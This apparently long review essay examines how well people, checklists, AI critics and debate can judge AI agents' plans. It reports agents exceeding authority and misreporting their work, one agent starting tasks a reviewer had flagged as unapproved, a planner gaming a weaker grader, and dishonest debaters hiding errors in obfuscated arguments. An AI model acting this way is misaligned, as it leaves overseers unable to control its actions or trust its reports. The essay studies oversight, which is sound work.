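A principal who delegates a task won't carry out the plan, so the agent's success with it matters more than the principal's. The participants' preferences predicted which plan worked better for the GPT-4o agent 55 per cent of the time in maths and 49 per cent in trivia. They were choosing plans for themselves, though, so this isn't quite a fair test. The reward models did worse than chance, picking the plan that worked better for the agent only 35 to 43 per cent of the time. A developer who trained an agent to write plans that these models score highly might get plans that look better but are less effective.

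### Prompts that make the reader question a plan

People may miss flaws because nothing prompts them to think before they approve a plan. In medicine and aviation, designers address this with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people at critical moments, for example with a checklist. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such functions on AI plans, with 214 participants who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks.

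For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it, and rated how ready the work was. What happened next depended on the group:

- One group picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed about the project. They could choose from a list of assumptions or write their own.
- Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
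- A combined group answered the question about assumptions and then the what-if question.
- The comparison group just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. The plan for analysing reviews of a productivity app contained an incorrect step, the plan for tidying up city council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The other two plans, for a short warm-up task and a persuasive essay, had no planted errors.

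Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions brought no extra benefit and may even have been harmful. But participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Similarly, people in Balepur and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell which plans helped them.

This is promising, but it doesn't settle whether asking about assumptions makes people better judges. It might only make them more suspicious of every plan, so that they approve fewer flawed plans but also reject more sound ones. Apart from the short warm-up, only the essay task could reveal this. Each kind of error also appeared in just one task, so the experiment can't show whether the prompts work better for incorrect steps than for missing ones. One reason to expect a difference is that people couldn't pick the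 missing step in the council minutes, although thinking about a neighbouring step might have brought it to mind.

The participants also had more information than someone using a coding agent's plan mode, who has to approve the plan before there is any output to inspect. The participants saw the finished draft, which carried over the errors planted in the plan, so a person who noticed something odd in a summary of the reviews could trace it back to the step that caused it.

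### How far the results apply to newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo and the four models that wrote plans for Balepur and colleagues are well behind the state of the art in late 2026. Newer models write much better plans. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, for example, GPT-5 produced almost four times as many correct plans as GPT-4o. The flaws in He and colleagues' experiment may also have largely disappeared. The currency plan failed because the assistant could take only one action per main step, and the researchers point out that agents in practice can take several.

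The people who review plans have changed less than the AIs that write them, and better plans may make the reviewers' job harder. The remaining flaws are likely to be subtler, and someone who sees one bad plan in 20 gets little practice at spotting them. But careless approval does less harm as plans improve, even if reviewers get no better at judging them.

Ghosh and colleagues' results depend less on any model's abilities, because the researchers fixed the plans in advance and planted the errors themselves. Participants judged the kind of long, fluent text that current models produce. But they were reviewing writing, which most adults have some experience with, rather than a plan for changing a database.

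### How experienced developers oversee agents

Studies of practice show what people do in their real work, though they can't measure how many flaws people miss. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents such as Claude Code at work. Thirteen had been programming for at least seven years, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

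These developers spread approval over several stages. They set limits on the agent before giving it a task, worked out a plan with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. In the planning stage, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call co-planning, developers contribute their knowledge before there is a finished plan to judge. This differs from the position of a principal who lacks that knowledge and can only accept or reject what the agent proposes.

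Even these developers found the agents' code difficult to review. One of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That saves a lot of reading, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and earlier research that Dhanorkar and colleagues cite has found agents' code that passed its tests and still didn't work. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. That can be reasonable for a developer who can fix most problems later, but it is riskier for a principal who couldn't repair the damage.

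*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, by Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), covers a group with even more expertise. It analyses what four prominent programmers wrote in 2025 about working with coding agents. All four settled the software's purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. They sometimes let agents draft specifications or suggest alternatives, but made the architectural decisions themselves.

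People who could judge an agent's plan better than almost anyone still chose to do much of the planning. They may not have trusted themselves to catch every flaw in somebody else's design. But planning is also quick for an expert, and they may have enjoyed it or wanted to understand their own software. They wrote about agents from before November 2025, when a new Claude model made coding agents noticeably more reliable. In a 2026 survey of a broader group of developers, Ververs and colleagues found that agents had taken on a larger role, although developers still considered themselves accountable for the work.

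### The failures that are hardest to notice

An agent can also depart from what a person wanted after that person has approved its plan. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints about this from Reddit. They searched 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 with the help of GPT-5.1 and found 4,367 that described at least one such failure. Users reported agents that exceeded their authority, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. The researchers excluded cases where the agent couldn't do the task.

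The researchers then described concrete failures to 73 experienced users of agents, and asked how severe each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. If these ratings are accurate, oversight works worst for the most severe failures. But the ratings are opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether users actually missed these failures. The two ratings also may not be independent, since people could rate a failure as severe partly because they imagine it going unnoticed for weeks.

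When Mittal and colleagues asked users to recall failures unprompted, many left out kinds of failure they had recognised in the concrete descriptions. The students and mechanics who judged an incomplete fault tree had the same difficulty with causes of car trouble.

Users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it was easier to notice than did users who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. For example, a clinic owner who had lost bookings in an earlier move might know to check for that. But some of the users who said they had never experienced a failure may have had one and missed it.

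## How much of the author's expertise the judge needs

A judge doesn't have to find a plan but still needs to know what makes a plan good. That could require less knowledge than the author has, the same knowledge, or a different kind.

A good test would have everyone in a group write plans, then judge plans that others wrote. If those who couldn't write a sound plan judged as well as those who could, judging would take less knowledge than writing. If only the successful writers judged well, both tasks would take the same knowledge. If skill at one had little to do with skill at the other, they would take different knowledge. Few studies have had the same people do both tasks, the exceptions including one that used grammar tests and another that used mathematical proofs.

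### Marking other people's grammar tests

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Kruger and Dunning argued that judging takes the same knowledge as doing. One of their examples was grammar. Someone who doesn't know a rule will break it when writing and overlook the mistake when reading.

Psychologists gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student either accepted that part or chose one of four other wordings. Four to six weeks later, the psychologists brought back the 17 students who scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. Each of them estimated how many answers were right on each of five other students' tests.

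The strong students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the weak students' marks at 0.37. The strong students were wrong by about 1.8 questions per test and the weak students by about 3.5. After reading better answers than their own, the weak students still rated their own performance as highly as before. The strong students realised they had overestimated how well others had done, and raised their estimates of their own rank.

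The same students took the test and marked it, and both tasks required them only to know which of the given wordings was right, not to write anything. The experiment therefore shows that judging takes the same knowledge as doing when a task has one right answer and the possible answers are supplied. A plan has no single right answer, and whoever writes it has to come up with the options. Even in grammar, most people who learn a foreign language can recognise a correct sentence before they can compose one.

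The weak students may also have been less careful, rushing through both the test and the marking. In another experiment, Kruger and Dunning tried to change people's skill directly. They gave 140 students logic puzzles, then gave a random half of them a ten-minute lesson in logic. The students then went back over their own answers and said which ones they thought were right. According to Kruger and Dunning, the lesson helped people recognise the limits of their ability. This supports the view that teaching people to do a task also teaches them to judge it, but the lesson covered ways of testing an argument, so it may have taught judging directly.

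### What the statistical criticism affects

Kruger and Dunning's paper is better known for the claim that people who do badly at something don't realise it, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Across their experiments, students in the bottom quarter scored in the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves in the 62nd. If the effect is real, principals who know too little to judge a plan will often believe they know enough.

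Much of the gap between how well students did and how well they thought they did comes from measuring both by rank, as an article in Fortune (2023) explains. By definition, students in the bottom quarter do better than only 12.5 per cent of the group on average, so any guess near the middle is a large overestimate. The lowest scorers guessed that they had beaten 62 per cent of the others, and the highest scorers guessed 68 per cent.

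Suppose every student, good or bad, guessed that they ranked at the 65th percentile. On average, the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by 22.5, although both groups knew equally little about where they stood. Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection and replied that if statistics alone explained the result, the top quarter's errors would be as large as the bottom quarter's. But the errors in this example are just as lopsided, because everyone guesses a little above average.

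The difference is smaller in raw scores. On the grammar test, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 12.9 questions correctly but got 9.2 right, while the top quarter thought they had answered 16.9 correctly and got 16.4 right.

The criticism doesn't affect the marking experiment, which compared the students' marks with true scores, not ranks. It also gives principals little reason to trust their own judgment, because if good and bad judges rate themselves almost equally highly, a principal's confidence is a poor guide to whether they can judge a plan.

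### Eight students and four proofs

Proofs are more like plans than grammar questions are, because a proof can be written in many ways and the writer has to find the steps. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight university students taking their first course on proofs. Each student first tried to prove that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, so is the number, and two succeeded.

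All eight then judged four arguments that earlier students had handed in as proofs of the same statement. Only one of the arguments was a proof.

| Argument | Fault | Students who judged it correctly at first | Students who judged it correctly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Muddled algebra that never gets from the square to the number | 4 | 5 |
| B | None | 5 | 8 |
| C | Jumps straight to the conclusion without proving it | 4 | 6 |
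| D | Proves a different statement | 2 | 7 |

On first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". After an hour-long interview, 26 were correct.

These numbers are some evidence that judging takes less knowledge than writing. The two students who had proved the statement gave at most eight of the 26 correct verdicts. The six who hadn't therefore got at least 18 of their 24 verdicts right, or 75 per cent, and guessing would have given them 12. One student who couldn't write a proof judged only one argument correctly at first but all four at the end.

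The students had help, though. The interviewer taught their course, and although she never told them whether an argument was a proof, she explained conventions, agreed with them on corrections to small mistakes and kept asking about their reasoning. Some of this help required mathematical knowledge, but some only prompted the students to keep checking. For example, the student who ended with four correct verdicts first accepted argument D. After the interviewer asked whether she had finished, she thought silently for half a minute and changed her mind. Eight students are too few to tell how much each kind of help contributed.

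The students who could write a proof also judged Argument D differently from those who couldn't. The argument assumes that the number is a multiple of 3 and shows that its square is one too, which is the converse of the statement. Seven students eventually rejected it, but only the two who had written a proof recognised that it proved the converse. Most of the others checked it line by line and found small errors. One student who accepted it called it the easiest of the four to understand.

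Plans can have the same kind of fault. Suppose a charity wants to know whether its tutoring raises pupils' marks, and an agent proposes to find the pupils whose marks rose most and count how many of them had tutoring. Each step may be sensible, but the charity couldn't learn from the result whether the tutoring works. If nearly every pupil had tutoring, most of those who improved would have had it even if it did nothing. A reader could understand every line of the plan and still miss this problem.

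Trying to write a proof first could also mislead a judge. One of the two successful students made a false start before finding her proof, and she later thought argument A contained the same mistake, which it didn't. Similarly, someone who has just written a plan may read another plan as a version of their own.

Selden and Selden see writing and judging proofs as overlapping skills. Writing requires more ideas to come to mind at the right moment, while a judge mostly follows the order on the page. But a judge who finds a gap may have to construct the missing part to see whether it can be filled. A plan with a line like "migrate the data safely" has the same kind of gap. The judge must either trust the author or work out how to do the migration, which requires the author's knowledge.

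Selden and Selden believe that mathematicians, unlike the degree students, can judge such proofs reliably, but they didn't test any mathematicians. Weber (2008) reports that research has found mathematics teachers also have trouble judging proofs.

### Knowing what to ask

People who doubt that judging takes less expertise often argue that the hard part of a task is knowing what to ask. *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000) describes how mathematicians ask and answer questions throughout their reading of a proof. For example, if a proof about every number x includes the words "Let x be a number", a mathematician checks that x hasn't already appeared, while a beginner sees nothing to check.

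People who think judging takes less knowledge reply that an average researcher can often recognise an important new idea they would never have had. That is plausible, but an average researcher already knows most of what the idea's author knows. The example shows that a judge can do without the author's talent, but it doesn't show that someone outside the field can judge.

Defenders also point out that someone who couldn't break into a computer system can easily tell whether another person has done so. But here the judge is assessing a result, which is often much easier than assessing a plan. Some services, which economists call credence goods, are hard to judge even afterwards. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never find out whether the advice was good.

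Dentistry is a typical case. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent of them, or about 50, recommended treatment. *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings*, from The Journalist's Resource, points out that even after treatment a patient may not know whether it was the best course or worth the cost. An unnecessary filling that holds and causes no pain looks the same to the patient as a necessary one.

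An agent's plan can also contain harmless but unnecessary steps. For example, an agent might propose a security audit before a small business changes its email provider. To reject the audit, the owner would have to know that the change is safe without it. An owner who doesn't know this has a reason to approve the audit, because refusing it seems riskier than paying for it.

The experiment shows how often patients get bad advice, but not how well they can judge it. The patient was working for the researchers, and nobody asked real patients to tell necessary treatments from unnecessary ones. Someone who accepted every dentist's recommendation would still have avoided unnecessary treatment 72 per cent of the time. The experiment also didn't compare judging with producing.

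The dentists had a reason to recommend too much treatment, and an agent may not have a similar one. Gottschalk and colleagues found that dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more free appointments, were more likely to propose unnecessary treatment. The number of dentists nearby made no significant difference. A patient who knows this can be more suspicious of a dentist with many free appointments, without knowing anything about teeth. This kind of knowledge about a plan's author can help a judge know when to be careful, but not which step is wrong.

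### What the principal knows and the author doesn't

Principals lack much of the domain expertise that a plan's author has, such as knowing how much a circuit can carry or how long a permit takes. But they usually know more about their own aims, including what the result is for, what must not change and what would be worth paying more for.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to plan the renovation of her kitchen. The plan includes these lines, each with a fault:

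| Line in the plan | Fault | What a judge must know to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Put tall cupboards along the window wall | She likes to eat breakfast by that window | Her aims |
| Connect the new oven to the existing sockets | The wiring can't carry that much current | The domain |
| Replace the rising main, Monday to Thursday | Her father, who lives with her, has a dialysis machine that needs running water | Both |

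She needs far less knowledge than the author to object to the cupboards. To see the fault in the oven line, she needs the same piece of knowledge that would let an electrician see it at once. Spotting the last fault takes both kinds of knowledge, as spotting the deleted records did in the clinic's plan. She will miss it unless she knows that the rising main is the pipe that brings water into the house.

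How much of the author's expertise a judge needs may depend on the kind of fault in the plan. Someone who can reliably reject plans that don't suit them may not know enough to tell whether a plan would work.

Reading a plan can also remind the principal of a requirement they never stated. The woman didn't mention the dialysis machine when she described the kitchen, because nothing about cupboards made her think of it. If the plan had read "No running water from Monday to Thursday", she would have noticed the problem immediately, and more easily than if the agent had asked her to list everything in the house that depends on water, gas or electricity. In this respect approving a plan is easier than specifying one, because the principal can react to a proposal instead of having to foresee every way the work might affect them.

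This advantage depends on the wording. "No running water" describes a consequence she understands, but "replace the rising main" describes an action whose consequence only someone with domain expertise can work out. If an agent describes how its steps would affect the principal's life or business, the principal can use what they know about their aims. But the agent has to know which effects to mention, because a complete list would be too long to read.

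A principal who writes the plan also applies their own aims to it, and may discover some of them while writing. Someone who had to arrange the renovation would learn that the plumber needs to turn the water off, and might then think of the dialysis machine. Approving a plan is much quicker but gives the principal fewer chances to discover such things. It may also change what they want. The woman might see a plan with tall cupboards and decide that the window doesn't matter much after all. That could be a sensible change of mind, or she could be giving in to a suggestion she would never have made herself.

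### Experts from a neighbouring field

When a principal lacks the expertise to judge a plan, an expert from a related field can be a worse reviewer than a novice. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble those of their own field but have different underlying causes. Familiar words and patterns make experts confident, so they don't check their judgment, while novices stay cautious because everything is unfamiliar to them.

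A consultant who has moved many online shops between websites might, for instance, approve a plan to move a hospital's prescription system overnight, because a shop that closes for six hours loses only some sales. A nurse who knows nothing about software would probably ask how the night shift would get prescriptions, since a ward can't wait six hours for them.

Mars's argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no new experiments. Mars predicts that experts do worse than novices, a much stronger claim than the familiar observation that expertise often fails to carry over to a new field. If Mars is right, a judge needs expertise and also needs to know where it stops applying.

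*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that domain knowledge is necessary for judging but not sufficient. A novice who reads an AI's medical advice may notice its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an urgent case. But Forum AI, the researchers' company, which builds automated judges out of experts' standards, also looks for experts who can separate evidence from interpretation and spot hidden assumptions, and prefers those whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge. The company has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion, and the paper doesn't test whether experts who meet these criteria judge better than others.

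### What reviewers missed before the work began

Even the right experts can approve something unsound. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, until one of them found the flaw. A plan can be harder to judge than a proof, because a proof contains everything a judge needs to find a flaw, while a plan may depend on things nobody knows until someone carries it out.

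In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much expert ratings of research ideas changed after researchers carried the ideas out. The ideas were about language models, and some came from human experts and others from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each idea proposed a method and experiments to test it, so it was close to a plan. After other experts had rated the written ideas, Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 expert reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

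These are the average scores out of 10 for the 19 human ideas and the 24 AI ideas:

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone did the work, reviewers preferred the AI's ideas to the human ones on all four criteria. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four, although with so few projects those differences could be due to chance. Scores for the AI's ideas clearly fell more than scores for the human ideas. In most cases, a project's early ratings also correlated only weakly with its later ones.

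The first reviewers missed some things that no expert could have known for certain, such as whether a method would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers often assumed success in this way.

But they also missed weaknesses that were visible in the proposals. Reviewers of the finished work complained that a project lacked comparisons with established methods, needed too much computing power or would not apply widely, all of which reviewers of the original ideas had almost entirely overlooked. Any experienced researcher knows that a new method needs to be compared with established ones. The reviewers seem to have known this without thinking of it, like the car mechanics who made too little allowance for missing branches of a fault tree.

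The AI's ideas were also less feasible. Six of its 24 ideas included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. One reviewer had been enthusiastic about the human evaluation in one of these ideas. None of the human ideas needed this change. The overall result was the same without the six ideas, so infeasible evaluations explain only a small part of it.

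The reviewers judged other people's ideas, and Si and colleagues didn't compare how well each person judged ideas with how well they produced them. The study shows only that people with the expertise to write such ideas can judge them badly. It covered a narrow area of research, how to word instructions for language models, and used an AI model from 2024. A newer model might write ideas that are better, or that are only more convincing.

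### Picking the better of two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts a more precise question with a known answer. Each expert read about two research ideas with the same goal, such as tricking a language model into breaking its safety rules, and predicted which had performed better in most of the published tests. The 25 experts had written an average of 18.6 papers and judged ideas on topics they knew. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

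The majority of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, which is no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also picked out the best expert on each topic, and together these experts scored 60 per cent. That is no evidence of skill, because if five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the best of them would score about 69 per cent on average.

Agreement between the experts doesn't suggest skill either. An expert agreed with the majority about 75 per cent of the time. If five people answered by tossing coins, each would agree with the majority about 69 per cent of the time, because their own answer counts towards it.

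Like the people in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, these experts were choosing between candidates worth trying, so they may still be able to recognise a hopeless one. Wen and colleagues asked the experts only to judge ideas, not to produce any, so this experiment also doesn't compare judging with producing in the same people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of task, says that such outcomes are very hard to predict but that researchers routinely form useful intuitions about them. If these experts had such intuitions, the intuitions were too weak to show up in 45 pairs.

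A language model judged pairs of ideas better after training on past results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent on a test set of 1,585 pairs. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs labelled with the winning idea, it scored 77 per cent. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. On the experts' 45 pairs, the trained model, combined with a program that searched for related papers, scored 64.4 per cent. That is only seven more correct answers than the experts gave, so the larger test is better evidence that the model learned something.

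The training taught the model which ideas had succeeded but not how to come up with them. This is some of the best evidence that judging can take different knowledge from producing. The experts had years of practice at research, but most had probably seen the results of far fewer comparisons than the model had. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering left its accuracy at about 48 per cent, which suggests that it learned patterns it couldn't explain. A principal might get accurate verdicts from such a judge but no reasons, and so not know how to repair a rejected plan.

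Research on expertise offers a possible explanation. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A researcher who spends months on each project gets feedback slowly and rarely finds out how a rejected idea would have done.

The same reasoning suggests that some people who can't write a plan might still judge one well. A support worker at a booking software company may never have planned a clinic's move to a new booking service, but has heard from hundreds of customers about lost appointments and double reminders. That person might catch flaws that a good engineer who has done two such moves would miss. The clinic's owner, who may change booking services once in ten years, gets almost no feedback of this kind.

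## Ways to make judging cheaper, and what they still require

A principal who knows too little to judge a plan can sometimes rely on knowledge someone else has put into a list, an AI critic or a test. Trying out part of the plan can also help, because the result may show a flaw the principal couldn't foresee. These methods give the principal new information, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' questions about assumptions only prompted readers to think harder.

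### Lists of defects

The simplest aid is a list of common defects in plans, which the judge or an AI system checks for one by one. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a set of instructions for Claude Code that combines such lists with user approval. The agent writes a decision record, a specification, a plan and a set of tasks, and the user must approve each one before the agent starts the next. Before each approval, a separate reviewer agent checks the document against a fixed list of defects for its type. The main agent is supposed to correct the defects the reviewer labels "blocking" and pass the other findings to the user.

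Reviewer reports survive from four of the seven projects. The reviewer found at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents on first review, including three of the four plans. The table shows some of the defects the reviewer cited. The last column is an interpretation, not a finding of the study.

| Defect | Document | Blocking findings that cite it | What a judge needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
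| Technical claim without proof | Specification | 15 | To look for a source |
| Subjective standard for success | Specification | 11 | To notice words such as "fast" or "clear" |
| Check that can't be run as written | Tasks | 9 | To know the tools, or try the check |
| Approved decision left out | Specification | 8 | To compare two documents |
| Step without a check | Plan | 5 | To read the plan |
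| Impossible order | Plan | 3 | To know what each step depends on |
| Requirement that no step meets | Plan | 3 | To compare two documents |

A careful reader can spot most of these defects without knowing the field. This may be why Abdo and Brom could use the same lists for software, books and a research paper. But a list that suits every field leaves out dangers specific to one, such as patients booking after the clinic's export.

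The study doesn't show how accurate the reviewer was, because nobody established which findings were real defects or how many defects it missed. The instructions described "no defect found" as the usual answer, but the reviewer gave that answer in only five of 111 reports. Either most documents were poor or the reviewer tended to object regardless of their quality. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code carried out the analysis under their direction.

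In one case, the reviewer found a problem but couldn't stop it. The main agent had asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks. The reviewer reported that nobody had approved them. The agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes without asking the users, who later ordered it to undo the replacement. A list protects a principal only if the agent under review can't decide for itself what to do about the findings.

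### Rubrics for a particular task

Checklists can be more useful when they are more specific. Abdo and Brom cite earlier research in which inspectors of software requirements found more faults by looking for particular classes of defect than by using a generic checklist. A rubric is even more specific, listing what a good answer to one task must contain.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a language model extract rubrics from published research papers. For each paper, the model described the researchers' original goal and listed the features a good plan would need, and a second model cut the list to ten. Goel and colleagues then trained a model to write plans for these goals, and a copy of that model without this training graded the plans. The planner and the grader started with the same abilities, but only the grader saw the rubric,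 which made judging a plan easier than writing one.

One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. About half of the rubric repeated requirements stated in the goal, and the rest added requirements the goal didn't mention, such as when the system should stop making changes. A reader without expertise is most likely to overlook these unstated requirements.

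Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 per cent of the time and rated 84 per cent of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. But nobody carried out the plans. In Si and colleagues' study, experts' ratings of an AI's research ideas fell after other researchers tried them.

In a test with a smaller model, training with general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws", improved the model's plans, and adding task-specific rubrics brought another large gain. A stronger model judged that the plans satisfied 12 per cent of rubric items before training. This rose to about 21 per cent when the grader used in training had only the guidelines, and to about 30 per cent when it also had the rubrics.

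Training against a rubric can also produce plans that only look better. After about 120 training steps, the scores from the model's own grader kept rising, but those from a stronger grader no longer did. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues chose an earlier version of the trained model to avoid this problem, but the experts still found its plans more feasible than the original model's only 36 per cent of the time. A principal who ticks off a list could likewise approve a plan that covers everything but costs too much.

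The expertise in these rubrics came from researchers who had already finished the work, so rubrics, like checklists, help least with new kinds of project. A rubric can also favour the method of the project it came from. In the documentation example, one item required the system to learn by trial and error, so a good plan using another method would have lost a mark.

### AI critics

An AI critic can look for flaws in a plan without a checklist made for the task. The judge then decides which of its objections to accept. The judge needs less expertise this way if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it.

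In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to look for flaws in short summaries of some aspect of a text, either alone or with up to eight criticisms written by a language model. Those given the criticisms reported about 50 per cent more flaws.

People might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writers had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. People found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without it. The writers considered 71 per cent of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73 per cent when they didn't. The model therefore helped people find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy, but even with help they missed over half of the planted ones.

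These judges could check an objection by looking at the text, but objections to a plan are often harder to check. If a critic says that an import will drop recurring appointments, the clinic owner has to know the software, find someone who does, or test the import.

Saunders and colleagues also proposed comparing three abilities in the same model: producing an answer, recognising whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. When a model recognises a flaw but can't explain it, that information doesn't reach the judge. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though these were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between recognising flaws and explaining them was narrowing. Newer models are much better critics, as GPT-5's results on olympiad proofs show, but a judge still needs an explanation to tell a good objection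 from a bad one.

### Critics that check other critics

A principal who can't tell which objections are sound could ask another AI system to check them. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a system in which a reviewer examines code or a plan, a critic challenges the review, and the main agent makes changes only after the two have settled on a review. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

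The researchers compared this system with simpler ones on programming problems, reviews of proposed code changes, and real software issues. They scored the reviews using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when an agent finds more of what human reviewers found and adds fewer other comments.

| System | Programming problems solved (of 105) | Match with human reviews (F1) | Software issues fixed (of 500) |
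|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| Three reviewers and a chief reviewer | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |

Adding one or two reviewers made no difference to results on the programming problems. The reviewer and critic together did best on those problems but worst at matching human reviews. In one case, the critic raised a real concern, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus". A principal who saw the two agents agree might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

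The F1 score rose to 0.533 after Qiu and Gill told the critic to separate objections backed by code from other concerns, and told the reviewer to answer those concerns with evidence from the code. They wrote these instructions after studying failures on the same set of reviews, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. A principal can still ask a critic for similar evidence, such as the line in a help page that shows a step won't work.

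A critic can also make a plan worse. In one software task, the user wanted a new option for writing files. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone used the software to read files separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent made extra changes to handle that case, and its code failed the tests. The agent with no reviewer solved the task with a smaller change. To prevent this, a principal needs to know what they asked for and be willing to refuse plausible additions, but doesn't need to understand the code.

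The system with a reviewer and critic fixed 18 more of the 500 software issues than the agent without a reviewer, but used about 4.5 times as much text. Qiu and Gill didn't measure plan quality separately, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about judging plans.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program:

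1. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The writer goes through the calculation to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes a single step, which relies on a library (a collection of ready-made code).
4. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system uses a different version.
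5. The judge looks up the version.

The judge has settled the dispute without reading most of the code. The two systems used their expertise to find the decisive question, and the judge only had to know how to check a version number.

Debate works if the system arguing for the right answer can find the flaw in the other's argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that it often can't. In debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

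As a simplified example, suppose a very large number N is the product of two large primes that neither debater knows.

1. The honest debater uses a fast test to show that N isn't prime. The test doesn't reveal the factors.
2. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime. They divide the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 1,000 parts and claim that no part contains a factor.
3. Both debaters know that one of these 1,000 claims is false, because the test has shown that N has factors.
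4. The honest debater has to say which claim is false. Doing this reliably would amount to factoring N, which nobody knows how to do quickly.
5. A random guess is right once in 1,000 times. Even then, the dishonest debater can divide that part into 1,000 smaller ones, and the chance of being right twice in a row is one in a million.

If the judge rejected any long argument whenever the opponent said it contained a mistake, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument by saying the same about it. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge finds that almost every step they check is correct.

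Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried by the physics problems in their experiments, where the dishonest arguments didn't look unusual. An expert may distrust an argument because of long experience with similar problems but be unable to explain why to a layperson.

The honest debater can't always avoid the problem by writing out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI can check but far too long for the AI to write out in a form a person can check.

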